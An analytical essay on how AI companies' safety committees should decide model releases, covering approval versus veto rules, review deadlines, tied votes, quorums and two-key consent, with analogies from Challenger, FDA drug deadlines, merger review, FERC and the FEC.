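The timing also mattered because Thiokol had already signed its approval. Its engineers were in effect trying to withdraw it, which put them in the position of people using a veto. A safety committee could face the same problem if it approved a model and then saw a worrying test result a few days before launch. The company could avoid this with a rule that certain kinds of new evidence cancel an approval and require the developer to make its case again.

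The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers and managers at both organisations had come to accept damaged seals as normal over several years, because shuttles kept returning safely with them. She calls this the "normalization of deviance", and rejects the idea that managers knowingly took a reckless gamble under pressure. On her account, NASA's managers questioned the recommendation not to launch by the technical standards they had always applied, and Thiokol's engineers had brought a weak analysis.

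Vaughan's reading is compatible with Lund's memory of the burden shifting, but it implies a different remedy. Protecting the engineers might have helped if the trouble was fear of blame, but if everyone had gradually accepted a flaw, protected engineers might still have approved the earlier flights. An AI safety committee could make the same mistake by clearing one model after another with the same weakness. It would need to set a limit in advance and check each model against it, without treating the last release as proof that the weakness is harmless.

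### A committee inside a company

The FDA's reviewers work full time for the government and gain nothing when a drug sells well. A company's safety committee may consist of part-time members whom the board appointed and can replace, and some may own shares. The committee can also easily see who loses from a wrongful hold, because those people include the product team, the chief executive and the members' fellow directors.

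Under the earlier formula, a reviewer who expected 99 units of blame for a dangerous release and one for a wrongful hold would hold back anything with more than a 1% risk. If the company raised the blame for a wrongful hold to 25 units, the threshold would rise to 20%, the same as in the weak veto example. An approval rule doesn't produce a cautious committee if its members are blamed heavily for saying no.

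Owning company shares adds to the pressure not to delay a release. Suppose a member owns $2 million of stock, a delay would cut the share price by 2%, and a release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that cuts the price by 30%. The delay would cost the member $40,000, while the expected loss from the release is only $6,000. Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company, and the share price needn't reflect that harm.

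Reviewers may also be blamed less for a bad AI release than for a bad drug. Investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used, and members can argue that a rival's model would have done the same damage. But a member with a career outside the company may care more about their reputation there than about the board's approval. For example, nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned over the company's drone plans.

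The direction of the bias probably varies between committees, and there is little evidence about any of them. Outsiders don't know, for example, how often members of OpenAI's committee have had doubts about a release and kept quiet.

### Changing what members risk

A company could require every member to record a vote, so that nobody can let the deadline pass unnoticed. DeScioli and colleagues' results suggest this might work. Under threat of punishment, 15% of takers took the 85 cents when they could get it only by actively choosing it, compared with the 51% who had let the time run out. Under a veto, members would have to write either "objection" or "no objection". A member who wrote "no objection" would be nearly as answerable for the release as one who approved it.

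Named votes also expose dissenters to the people who can replace them. The company could give the votes to an outside auditor or regulator and publish them later, but members would still have to trust that the chief executive couldn't find out sooner. Members might also agree in private to vote unanimously, so that nobody stands out.

Requiring written reasons can help if the rule applies to every vote. If only objectors have to explain themselves, members have even more reason to stay silent. The form should accept missing evidence as a reason, since Boisjoly had a sound worry that he couldn't quantify. Written reasons don't guarantee a better decision, because Thiokol's managers faxed NASA their technical reasons for launching and the launch went ahead. Members who expect an inquiry may also write with its lawyers in mind and leave out their real doubts.

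Fixed terms would make it harder for a board to remove a member for objecting, but they would also protect a member who approves everything. Protection from lawsuits has a similar drawback, because a member who can never be liable has less reason to read the evidence before signing. The law can already favour inaction. Baron and Ritov (1994) noted in *Reference points and omission bias* that US drug companies were liable for harm from their vaccines but not for harm from failing to make them. A company could pay the legal costs of members who acted in good faith, but not of those who voted without reviewing the model. It could also bar members from owning its shares, though this would rule out some experts who already hold them.

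Finally, the committee could publish its holds. FDA staff regularly put new drug trials on hold, so it is ordinary for a reviewer there to object. Regularly publishing the number of holds might make objections seem equally normal at an AI company. But executives who wanted to avoid a published hold could withdraw a model just before the committee objected, and a detailed explanation of a hold could tell attackers what the model can do. A committee might also hold back a safe model to look independent.

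The committee could reduce these problems by publishing totals after a delay and including models the company withdrew during review. It could also re-examine each held model a year later. By then a rival may have released something similar, or the company may have released a later version, and either release would give the committee some evidence of whether the hold was necessary.

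## What should happen when the time for review runs out?

If a release can go ahead once the review time runs out, the safety body has only a veto, even if the rules call its consent an approval. If the release still has to wait for the body's decision, a deadline can hurry the reviewers without taking the decision away from them. The FDA has a deadline of that kind for new drugs, and it approves many more of them just before the date than just after it. Researchers disagree about whether the drugs approved just before the deadline are less safe. Outside testers of OpenAI's models have recently had between eight days and four weeks, and some have reportedly had less than a week.

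### The parts of a review clock

An approval rule can become a veto, or the reverse, depending on what starts, stops and extends the review clock and what happens when it expires. For example, a committee might have 14 days to object to a model.

If the review period starts with the developer's notice, the developer can send a one-page notice on the first day and the test results on the twelfth, leaving the committee two days to read them. If it starts when the file is complete, somebody has to decide when that is. If the committee decides, it can hold up a model for as long as it keeps finding gaps, just as Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide. The committee formally has a veto, but its silence now blocks the release, because the developer can't launch until the committee accepts the file.

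The committee may also have questions during the 14 days. If the clock keeps running while the committee waits for answers, a slow reply from the developer leaves less time for review. Stopping the clock until the developer answers means that a slow reply only delays the developer's own launch.

A committee that can extend its deadline without limit can hold a model for as long as a committee with a right of approval can, but only if someone remembers to extend the deadline. If all five members are away, the model is still released on the fifteenth day. If the chair can extend the deadline alone, only one person has to be paying attention. If only the chief executive can extend it, the committee gets more time when management thinks it needs more, and management may misjudge that.

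When the time for review runs out, a release can be deemed approved, deemed refused or referred to a higher body, such as the full board. Deemed refusal keeps the model unreleased, as an approval rule with no deadline would, but it gives the developer a dated decision to appeal. If the case is referred, the rules also need a default in case the higher body runs out of time.

| Rule on paper | Clock setting | Rule in practice |
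|---|---|---|
| Approval | Deemed approval after 14 days | Veto |
| Approval | Deemed refusal after 14 days | Approval, with a date from which the developer can appeal |
| Veto | Clock starts when the committee accepts the file | Approval of the file, then a veto over the model |
| Veto | Committee can extend without limit | Approval, if somebody remembers to extend |
| Either | Referral to the board after 14 days | Depends on what happens if the board is silent too |

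Extending the deadline once can make a large difference if members are slow rather than permanently absent. In the earlier five-member example, each member responded with probability 0.6, and a veto needing three objections released 54% of dangerous models. Suppose a missing vote automatically extends the deadline once, and each silent member then has another 60% chance of responding. Participation rises to 1 − 0.4², or 84%, and the veto releases only 20% of dangerous models. With the same extension, a rule requiring three approvals releases 90% of safe models, up from 57%.

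### The merger clock

US merger law uses a notify-and-wait system in which regulators can extend the wait. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, they can merge. An agency that wants more time must send a "second request" for documents and data before the period ends. The agencies do this for only about 2–3% of deals. The companies must then wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied with the request.

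Merging companies can't gain by answering the agency's second request for information slowly, because the final 30 days don't start until they have answered. Complying often takes months and costs a lot, so they also have a reason to help the agency finish before it issues one. They can withdraw the notice and refile it within two business days, which gives the agency a fresh 30 days, and they can do this once without paying a second filing fee. Companies that do get a second request often agree to wait a further 60 to 90 days after complying, since an agency that runs short of time may sue rather than let the deadline pass.

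A safety committee could bargain for time in the same way, by warning that it will object on the fourteenth day unless the developer agrees to wait. The threat is credible only if the committee is allowed to object because it lacks information.

Regulators can still challenge a merger after the waiting period ends. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and sued in 2020 to undo the purchase. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled against the agency, partly because competitors such as TikTok had changed the market. A safety committee that keeps the right to object after its deadline could also act too late, especially if people have already downloaded the model.

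### A deadline that states tried to avoid

The US Clean Water Act sets a stricter deadline. A company that needs a federal licence for a hydroelectric dam, for instance, must ask the state to certify that the project will meet water-quality rules. The state can refuse, which blocks the licence, or it can attach conditions. But if it doesn't act within a reasonable period, which can't exceed a year, it loses the power to do either. The law calls this a waiver, and for the applicant it works as a deemed approval.

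Many reviews took longer than a year, so some applicants withdrew their requests and submitted them again, much as merging companies do. PacifiCorp, which owned dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California, did this for more than a decade, in later years under an agreement with both states. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, which lives downstream, challenged the practice. In January 2019 a federal appeals court held that resubmitting the same request didn't start a new one-year review period, and that the states had waived their authority.

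California later refused requests from two irrigation districts "without prejudice", meaning they could apply again. The districts argued that this was another way to avoid the deadline. The same court disagreed in 2022, because a refusal is a decision even if the applicant can apply again.

So the threat of deemed approval didn't reliably produce decisions on the merits within a year. It led first to a procedural formality for avoiding the deadline and then to provisional refusals. A safety committee under a hard deadline would probably learn to issue provisional refusals too. That is better than silence, since the committee can use a refusal to tell the developer what is missing, but it still needs someone working on the last day to issue one.

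### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The fullest evidence on deadlines and safety comes from the FDA. A 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies fees in return for quicker reviews. It now aims to decide on 90% of new drugs by a deadline. The deadline for a standard drug was originally 12 months and later 10, while a priority drug, one that offers a significant improvement on existing treatments, has a deadline of six months. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

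A drug must still wait if the agency's decision is late, but the delay could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains this risk and tracks the timing of 1,034 approvals from 1950 to 2008. Under the six-month target, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its sixth-month level. Approvals showed no such peak before the target was introduced.

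Daniel Carpenter, with Zucker and Avorn, had already reported in March 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than other drugs to have serious safety problems later. They counted a drug as having such problems if its maker withdrew it for safety reasons or it later received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

The FDA objected at once. It couldn't reproduce the figures, and Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said that the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter conceded some errors and published new numbers that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* compares them with the old ones, and Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety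 flags for last-minute meds* reports his results for a longer period.

| Version of the analysis | Troubled drugs among those approved just before a deadline | Troubled drugs among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Original, March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected, approvals from 1993 to 2005 | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |
| Corrected and extended through 2007 | 20% | 9.7% |

The corrected percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors can noticeably change the comparison. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings and said the FDA's own records omitted many more. The two sides also seem to have classified approvals differently, because 88 of 314 drugs is 28%, far from a vast majority.

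The 2012 study used more drugs and controlled for more factors, including the disease, the drug's priority status and the company's experience. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months had about 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis also contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the critics had an interest in the result, though they had good access to the agency's records.

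Later studies haven't settled the matter. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal FDA database to follow 219 drugs, of which 11 were withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 received new black-box warnings. How close a drug's approval came to the review deadline predicted neither outcome. Drugs given priority review were about 3.5 times as likely to get a new warning, but Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, relays the researchers' point that doctors accept more risk in treatments for serious conditions.

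That same year, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) reached a different answer in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*. Among 222 products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved near a deadline had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others. The study included biological products and counted FDA safety communications as events, which may explain some of the disagreement. Products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the event rate of the others, perhaps because the easiest cases finish first.

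Informal deadlines may matter too. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that about 15% of US drug approvals came in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported harm, even after adjusting for the disease and for priority status. The researchers suggest that the surges happen because regulators try to finish pending work before a break. They estimate that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they couldn't measure how many patients benefited from getting the drugs sooner.

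The 1992 law as a whole may have done little damage. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the law. Rushing at the deadline could still have made some decisions worse, if the extra reviewers funded by the fees made others better.

Research has firmly established that deadlines bunch approvals together, but their effect on safety remains disputed. The bunching is a warning for AI developers because it happened without any deemed approval. FDA reviewers could have met the deadline by refusing a drug, and Carpenter and colleagues note that a refusal often just sends the work back to the company. They suspect that deadlines harm the last stage of a review, when the agency settles the warning label and its plans for managing risk. An AI committee might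 likewise have reached a view on the model but have little time left for the terms of release, such as who gets access and what monitoring the developer must have in place.

### How many days AI testers get

OpenAI's testers spent six months on GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers of the company's o3 model had only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some had less than a week and that one called the approach "reckless".

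*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects firmer figures for later models from documents that OpenAI and its outside testers published. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and SecureBio specialises in biological threats.

| OpenAI model | Released | Outside tester | Length of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
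| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |

The three cases don't establish a steady decline in review time, because the two organisations do different work. The number of days is also a poor measure of a review's depth. Microsoft had more than 70 experts test GPT-5 over several weeks, and a large team with good automated tests can do more in a week than two people in a month. But Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its testers were less independent than METR's.

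A decision-maker also needs time after the tests. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, which left six days for METR's results to influence the decision. If OpenAI's safety committee had wanted another experiment, it would probably have had to ask for a delay.

Two newer arrangements separate outside review from launch dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed window, from 16 February to 16 March. Because no launch date defined the window, a launch couldn't cut the work short, but the assessment also gave no one a set time to stop a particular release.

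Anthropic takes a similar approach to its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each release under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For a full external review, it sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. The policy requires such a review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and omits important information from its public version.

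The 30 days don't have to come before a release, or even before the board and the trust look at the report, though Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing external review before the board and the trust see it. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't require outside reviewers to comment on it first. The reviewers can criticise a release afterwards, which may influence the next one. Because the policy attaches no consequence to a late review, the 30 days are a request rather than a review clock in the sense used here.

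### Who gains from delay

A deadline stops a committee from blocking a release by postponing its decision indefinitely. Such a delay lets the committee avoid giving reasons and leaves the developer with no decision to contest. A deadline also lets the developer plan, and it may push members to read the file sooner. The FDA's experience after 1992 suggests that deadlines speed up reviews, though new fees also paid for more reviewers.

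But if the model launches automatically on the fifteenth day, the developer benefits from answering the safety body's questions slowly, even if it isn't trying to stall. Under an approval rule, a fixed launch date can have much the same effect once the company has told customers and booked a launch event.

A developer gains much less by delaying if the clock runs only while the file is complete. Suppose the committee has 14 days, asks for a missing test after five, and waits ten days for the result. It then has nine days left, and the review ends 24 days after it began. The developer caused ten days of delay and can shorten the next review by running the test beforehand.

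A review deadline works only if both sides know what a complete file contains. Otherwise the committee can keep asking for more experiments, and the developer can bury the important result in 2,000 pages and call the file complete. The company could publish a list of required tests in advance and give the committee three days to name anything missing. After that, only a new and serious finding should pause the review period, and the committee should have to explain in writing why it matters. The list will sometimes omit the test that turns out to matter most, so the committee also needs the right to refuse a model for lack of evidence when time runs out.

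The file must also describe the version of the model that the developer will release. Outside testers often work on earlier versions. SecureBio, for example, examined two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. If later training changes a model's behaviour, a file on the earlier version is incomplete, and the review clock should stop until the developer has repeated the affected tests.

Starting the clock only when the file is complete deals with a slow developer, but if the model is deemed approved when time runs out, it will still get through without the committee reviewing it. The FDA's arrangement for new drugs avoids this because reviewers face consequences for being late, while the drug stays unapproved until they decide. A company could copy this by treating a missed deadline as a refusal, sending the case to the full board the next day, and requiring the committee to explain the delay there.

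Members might then rush to avoid the embarrassment. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank" for drugs approved in busy periods, with a second review before the final go-ahead. A safety committee could do the same for any model it cleared in the last two days of its review period, with someone new to the case rereading the evidence before launch.

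## What should happen when the committee is evenly split?

A tied vote blocks a release if the committee must approve it, but allows the release if the committee can only veto it. A company that chooses either rule therefore also decides what happens in a tie, even if nobody discussed ties. An odd number of seats makes ties less likely but does not rule them out, because absences, conflicts of interest and vacancies can leave an even number of votes.

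### Two against two

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had four members in November 2025 (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, 2025). Fortune (2024) had listed four members a year earlier: Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

Suppose a committee of four splits evenly over releasing a new model. If release requires three approvals, the model stays unreleased. If a veto requires three objections, the developer can release it. The developer could remove this difference by letting any two members veto, which is equivalent to requiring three approvals, so a tie would block the release under either rule.

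A committee of five can also tie if one member recuses themselves, for example because they own shares in a rival developer, and the other four split two to two. If the rules require a majority of the full membership, the tie blocks the release when the committee has to approve it, but lets it go ahead when the committee only has a veto. OpenAI's committee has had five members since Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, assuming nobody has left. The OpenAI Foundation notes that in his job as a government adviser he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations, which doesn't stop him from voting on the committee.

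A tied vote is also evidence about whether a model is dangerous. Suppose, as in the earlier arithmetic, that each member independently votes to release 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, and that 2% of 10,000 candidates are dangerous. A committee of four would tie on about 476 safe models and 31 dangerous ones, so a model with a tied vote has about a 6% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2% for all candidates. Holding back every tied model is worthwhile if a wrongful release does more than about 15.5 times as much harm as a wrongful hold.

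| What a tie does in a committee of four | Dangerous models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the model back | 2.7% | 94.8% |
| Releases the model | 18.1% | 99.6% |
| Leaves the choice to the chair | 10.4% | 97.2% |

These figures are based on the assumption that members disagree because they read the evidence slightly differently. If two members always vote for release and two always vote against, a tie provides no information about the model.

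### How an absence can change the result

Delaware law governs OpenAI and many other US companies. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board committee by default has a quorum when a majority of its current members attend, and it acts by a majority of those present. A company can choose a different quorum of at least a third of the members, and can require more votes.

For a committee of four, the default quorum is three. Suppose two members support a release and two oppose it.

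| Who takes part | If the release needs approval | If the committee can only veto |
|---|---|---|
| All four vote | Held back | Released |
| All four attend, but one opponent abstains | Held back | Released |
| One opponent is absent | Released, two to one | Released |
| Both opponents are absent | Held back, no quorum | Released, no quorum |
| One supporter is absent | Held back | Held back, two to one |
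| Both supporters are absent | Held back, no quorum | Released, no quorum |

Under the approval rule, an opponent who attends and abstains has the same effect as one who votes no, because two yes votes are not a majority of the four members present. If the opponent stays away, two yes votes are a majority of three and the committee approves the model. An absence therefore counts as a no only if it leaves the committee without a quorum.

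A quorum requirement gives members a reason to stay away. If one of two opponents is ill on the day of an approval vote, the other can block the release by not attending, which leaves the meeting without a quorum. Under a veto, if one of two supporters is ill, the other can save the release in the same way. A company could discourage this by stopping the review clock whenever a meeting lacks a quorum, so that nobody can secure a launch by skipping the meeting.

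Recusal causes a similar problem. Suppose one of five members has a conflict of interest, another is away, and the other three vote two to one for release. Two votes are a majority of those present if the member with the conflict leaves the room, but not if that member stays without voting, because four people are then present. The committee's rules should therefore specify whether a recused member counts as present.

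Without a meeting, a Delaware committee can act only if every member consents in writing. Three of four members could approve a release in a ten-minute call, but they could not do it by email if the fourth never replied. A company that rushes a decision by email has switched from majority to unanimous approval, perhaps accidentally.

Vacancies also matter. For a full board, Delaware's default quorum is a majority of all seats, including empty ones. In one case, a three-seat board had shrunk to a single director, who issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that he could not validly do either alone. But the default for committees counts only the directors still serving on the committee, so the last member of a safety committee could be a quorum of one. A company can prevent this by setting a minimum number in its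 rules.

OpenAI's committee belongs to a nonprofit, and Delaware lets the charter of a corporation without stock depart from these rules. Outsiders don't know how the committee counts an absent member.

### Electricity rules that took effect on a tie

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity in the United States, reviews rate changes under a notify-and-wait rule. A utility gives 60 days' notice of a change to its prices or the rules that affect them. FERC can reject the change by majority vote if the result would not be "just and reasonable". If FERC doesn't act, the change takes effect.

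FERC has five seats, but all five were filled only 46% of the time between January 2009 and April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)* (2025). Democrats and Republicans held equal numbers of seats 29% of the time.

Mondaq's *DC Circuit Holds That FERC Deadlock Is Unreviewable* describes a tie at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) over an auction that set payments to power plants in New England. Connecticut's attorney general and the campaign group Public Citizen objected that the rates resulted from an abuse of market power. The commissioners split two to two, and the rates took effect. When the objectors asked FERC to reconsider, its secretary replied that there was no order to reconsider. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that it had nothing to review, because no majority had voted either way.

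In 2018, Congress changed the law so that if the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) fails to act on a rate change because its commissioners are split two to two, the failure counts as an order accepting the change. Each commissioner must publish a written explanation. Opponents can ask FERC to reconsider, and if it deadlocks again for 30 days, they can go to court. The same provision applies if the commission loses its quorum.

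The new procedure had a major test in 2021. PJM, which runs the electricity market in 13 states and the District of Columbia, holds auctions in which power plants promise to have capacity available three years later. In 2019 FERC ordered it to extend a minimum bid to plants with state subsidies, which made those plants, including many renewable and nuclear ones, less likely to win. On 30 July 2021 PJM proposed a much narrower minimum. The change took effect on 29 September because the commissioners were "divided two against two as to the lawfulness of the change", according to FERC's *Notice of Filing Taking Effect by Operation of Law* (2021).

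The commissioners' explanations show that a tie can reveal little about what members want. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in Opposition*, Richard Glick and Allison Clements supported PJM's plan. Mark Christie voted against it but called the existing rule "unsustainable" and wanted to replace or significantly change it. If the law had required affirmative approval, the tie would have preserved a rule that three of the four commissioners wanted to change. A safety committee might similarly split over a release that most members would accept with tighter access or better monitoring, so the chair should put those options to a vote before declaring a tie.

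FERC did not act on the requests to reconsider, and in December 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the change. The court treated the commissioners' statements as part of the record, as the law firm Bracewell (2023) explains. Legal Planet's *Reviewing Agency Indecision* (2023) points out that it is hard to judge a commission's reasons when its members disagree completely. Still, PJM's opponents got a court ruling on the change itself, which the New England objectors could not get because they had no order that a court could review.

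A second tie, in October 2021, allowed utilities to form a regional electricity market in the Southeast. FERC later approved related rate provisions by majority vote, but in 2023 an appeals court cancelled those approvals and sent them back to the commission. Review that takes two years can still correct an electricity tariff, but it would do little about a model whose parameters people had downloaded on the first day.

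### Ties that leave things as they were

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces US campaign finance law and has six seats, which the two main parties typically share equally. It needs four votes to pursue a violation, so a three-to-three split means no enforcement. This is an approval rule for enforcement, and it protects the accused. At the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), by contrast, a tie lets a utility's new rate through, because the members must vote to block it.

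The Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members* (2009) found that Federal Election Commission members deadlocked in about 13% of enforcement matters and 17% of requests for advisory opinions in the year to June 2009, always along party lines. The commission's own figures for April 2019 to April 2023 show at least one split vote in 289 (64%) of the 451 closed cases it had discussed in closed session. These cases didn't necessarily end in a tie, since commissioners may have split on one question and agreed on another. The two sets of figures therefore can't show how fast deadlock grew, but they show that disagreement had become routine.

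Critics see these deadlocks as proof that the FEC can't enforce the law. Defenders reply that Congress divided the seats to prevent one party from prosecuting the other, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Election Commission* explains. This defence depends on which harm Congress most wanted to prevent. A company that most wants to prevent wrongful releases could use the same reasoning to justify letting a tie hold a model back, but it would be a poor reason to let a tie release one.

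A tie at the US Supreme Court leaves the lower court's ruling in place and sets no national precedent. In 2016, after a justice's death left eight members, the Court split four to four over whether public-sector unions could charge fees to workers who hadn't joined. The fees survived because a lower court had upheld them, but a full Court ruled against such fees in 2018.

A safety committee could let a tie confirm the recommendation of the staff who examined the model before the committee did. A tie would then release the model or hold it back depending on the test results. But at OpenAI, company leadership appoints the advisory group that makes the recommendation, so the executives who wanted a launch would have chosen the people who settled the tie.

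### Six ways to settle a tie

A company can start with an odd number of seats, which has little downside and prevents ties when everyone votes. The main objection is that FERC has five seats and still spent more than a quarter of those years evenly divided. The Senate has found it easier to confirm commissioners in pairs, one from each party, which can leave the fifth seat empty. A company's board can usually fill a vacancy faster, but it may not want to. If a veto needs three objections, each empty seat makes a veto harder to reach, so an executive who wants faster releases has a reason to delay the next appointment, whereas a rule requiring three approvals for a release would give that executive a reason to speed it up.

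Control over a committee's seats can be enough to stop it from acting. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) lists 15 US commissions that lacked a quorum for at least a month between January and early October 2025. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which needs three members to act, lost its quorum when the president removed two of its remaining four. The Federal Election Commission lost its quorum that April when a member resigned. A safety committee with only a veto would be easy to disable this way. The company could protect it by reducing the number of objections required whenever a seat falls empty. It could also adopt a grace period. The five-seat Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, can act with two members for six months after a vacancy leaves only two in office.

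The chair could have a casting vote, meaning an extra vote that breaks a tie. Delaware lets a company's charter give a named director more voting power, which normally carries over to committees. A casting vote guarantees a decision, but it lets one person decide the closest cases and makes the choice of chair much more important. In a committee of four, the chair needs one ally to win, while the chair's opponents need all three other votes. The fourth member is also wasted, since in the earlier arithmetic a committee of four with a casting vote releases 10.4% of dangerous models, the same as a committee of three. By convention, the Speaker of the British House of Commons avoids taking sides by voting for further debate where possible, and otherwise against changing the law. A safety committee's chair could have a similar duty to vote for more testing.

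FERC's chair has no casting vote but controls the agenda, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Provides Guidance on Reviewability of Constructive Approvals*. If a safety committee has two weeks to veto a release, control of the agenda could give its chair more power than a casting vote would, because the chair could let the release through by keeping an objection off the agenda until the deadline. Any member should therefore be able to demand a vote.

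An alternate member can replace someone who is absent or has a conflict of interest. Delaware law lets a board name alternates in advance. If it hasn't, the company's bylaws can allow the committee members who are present to choose another director, provided they all agree. An alternate restores an odd number but can't help when all four members of a committee attend and split two to two. The bigger weakness is that the alternate may cast the deciding vote after only one evening reading the file. At OpenAI, an alternate who also sat on the company's board would be less independent than the chair. A company could reduce both problems by naming one independent alternate a year ahead and sending that person every file.

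Referring a tie to the full board gives the decision to people with wider responsibilities, who can also weigh the commercial cost of a delay. This undermines one purpose of a safety committee, which is to keep commercial pressure out of the decision. If the board is friendlier to launches than the committee, two members who favour a release can hold out for a tie instead of persuading a third.

A company could instead treat a tie as a hold and set a date for a new vote, perhaps ten days later. The model stays unreleased in the meantime, and the developer knows when to expect an answer. But the same four people may split again, as the second stage at FERC suggests. The two who voted no could also face ten days of pressure to change their votes. Thiokol's managers took only half an hour to reverse their engineers' advice on Challenger. Before the committee adjourns, each side should therefore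 name a test result that would change its vote, and the developer should run those tests before the second meeting. The rules still need a default for a second tie. A permanent hold makes sense for downloadable models, while a limited release might be reasonable for a model the developer can switch off.

Finally, any member could be allowed to pause a release once, for about a week, by naming the evidence they want to see. A doubtful member could then ask for more time before a tie occurs, without having to vote no. The objection is that one member could delay every release. In the arithmetic for a committee of four, 34% of safe models would raise doubts in at least one member, and all of these would be delayed if every doubtful member used the right. If members could renew the pause, it would amount to a one-member veto. Allowing only one pause per model, regardless of how many members have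 doubts, would limit the delay to about a week. A member might still hesitate to use it, since colleagues would know who had postponed the launch.

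## Should the chief executive and the safety committee both have to agree?

Requiring both to agree improves safety mainly because the chief executive can't release a model without the committee's consent. The chief executive's consent adds little when the chief executive already wants to launch, though it does make someone answerable for the release. Two reviewers catch many more dangerous models than one only if they make different mistakes. Hospitals that have two nurses check each medicine have found that hard to arrange.

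### Two keys or one vote

Under two-key consent, the chief executive and the safety committee must each affirmatively approve a release. Each party's consent is a "key". The model stays unreleased if either party refuses or says nothing, or if the committee's vote is tied.

Giving the chief executive a seat on the committee, rather than requiring separate approval from each, makes a release easier to approve. Suppose the chief executive is one of five members and a release needs three votes. The chief executive can launch with two allies, even if the other two members object. If the chief executive's approval is required separately, a majority of the remaining four members, meaning three, must also agree. Separate approval also lets a chief executive who has doubts block a release that the committee supports.

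### What the chief executive's key adds

A chief executive who proposes a release has already decided in favour of it, and signing the approval only repeats that decision. If the committee would wrongly approve 20% of the dangerous models that reach it, and the chief executive always signs, requiring both to agree still lets 20% through.

The chief executive's approval is a stronger check when someone else, such as the head of a product team, proposes the release and the chief executive reviews the evidence afresh. Requiring the chief executive to sign on launch day can also help, because test results may have changed since the proposal.

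Requiring the chief executive's agreement also prevents them from later claiming that the committee made the decision. They may know things about the business that the committee doesn't, for instance that the team due to monitor misuse has lost half its staff. They can also put a hold into effect by ordering engineers to keep access switched off and telling business partners to wait, which a part-time committee usually can't do directly.

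### Two people near a nuclear weapon

The best-known precedent for two-key consent is the military's two-person rule. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), which a broader instruction replaced in 2020, states that the rule is meant to prevent one person acting alone from carrying out a wrong or unauthorised act on a nuclear weapon. Both people must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Both must also pass a reliability screening, and two people with only interim clearance can't form a pair. By this standard, someone who can't tell a good safety test from a bad one wouldn't qualify as a keyholder for AI releases.

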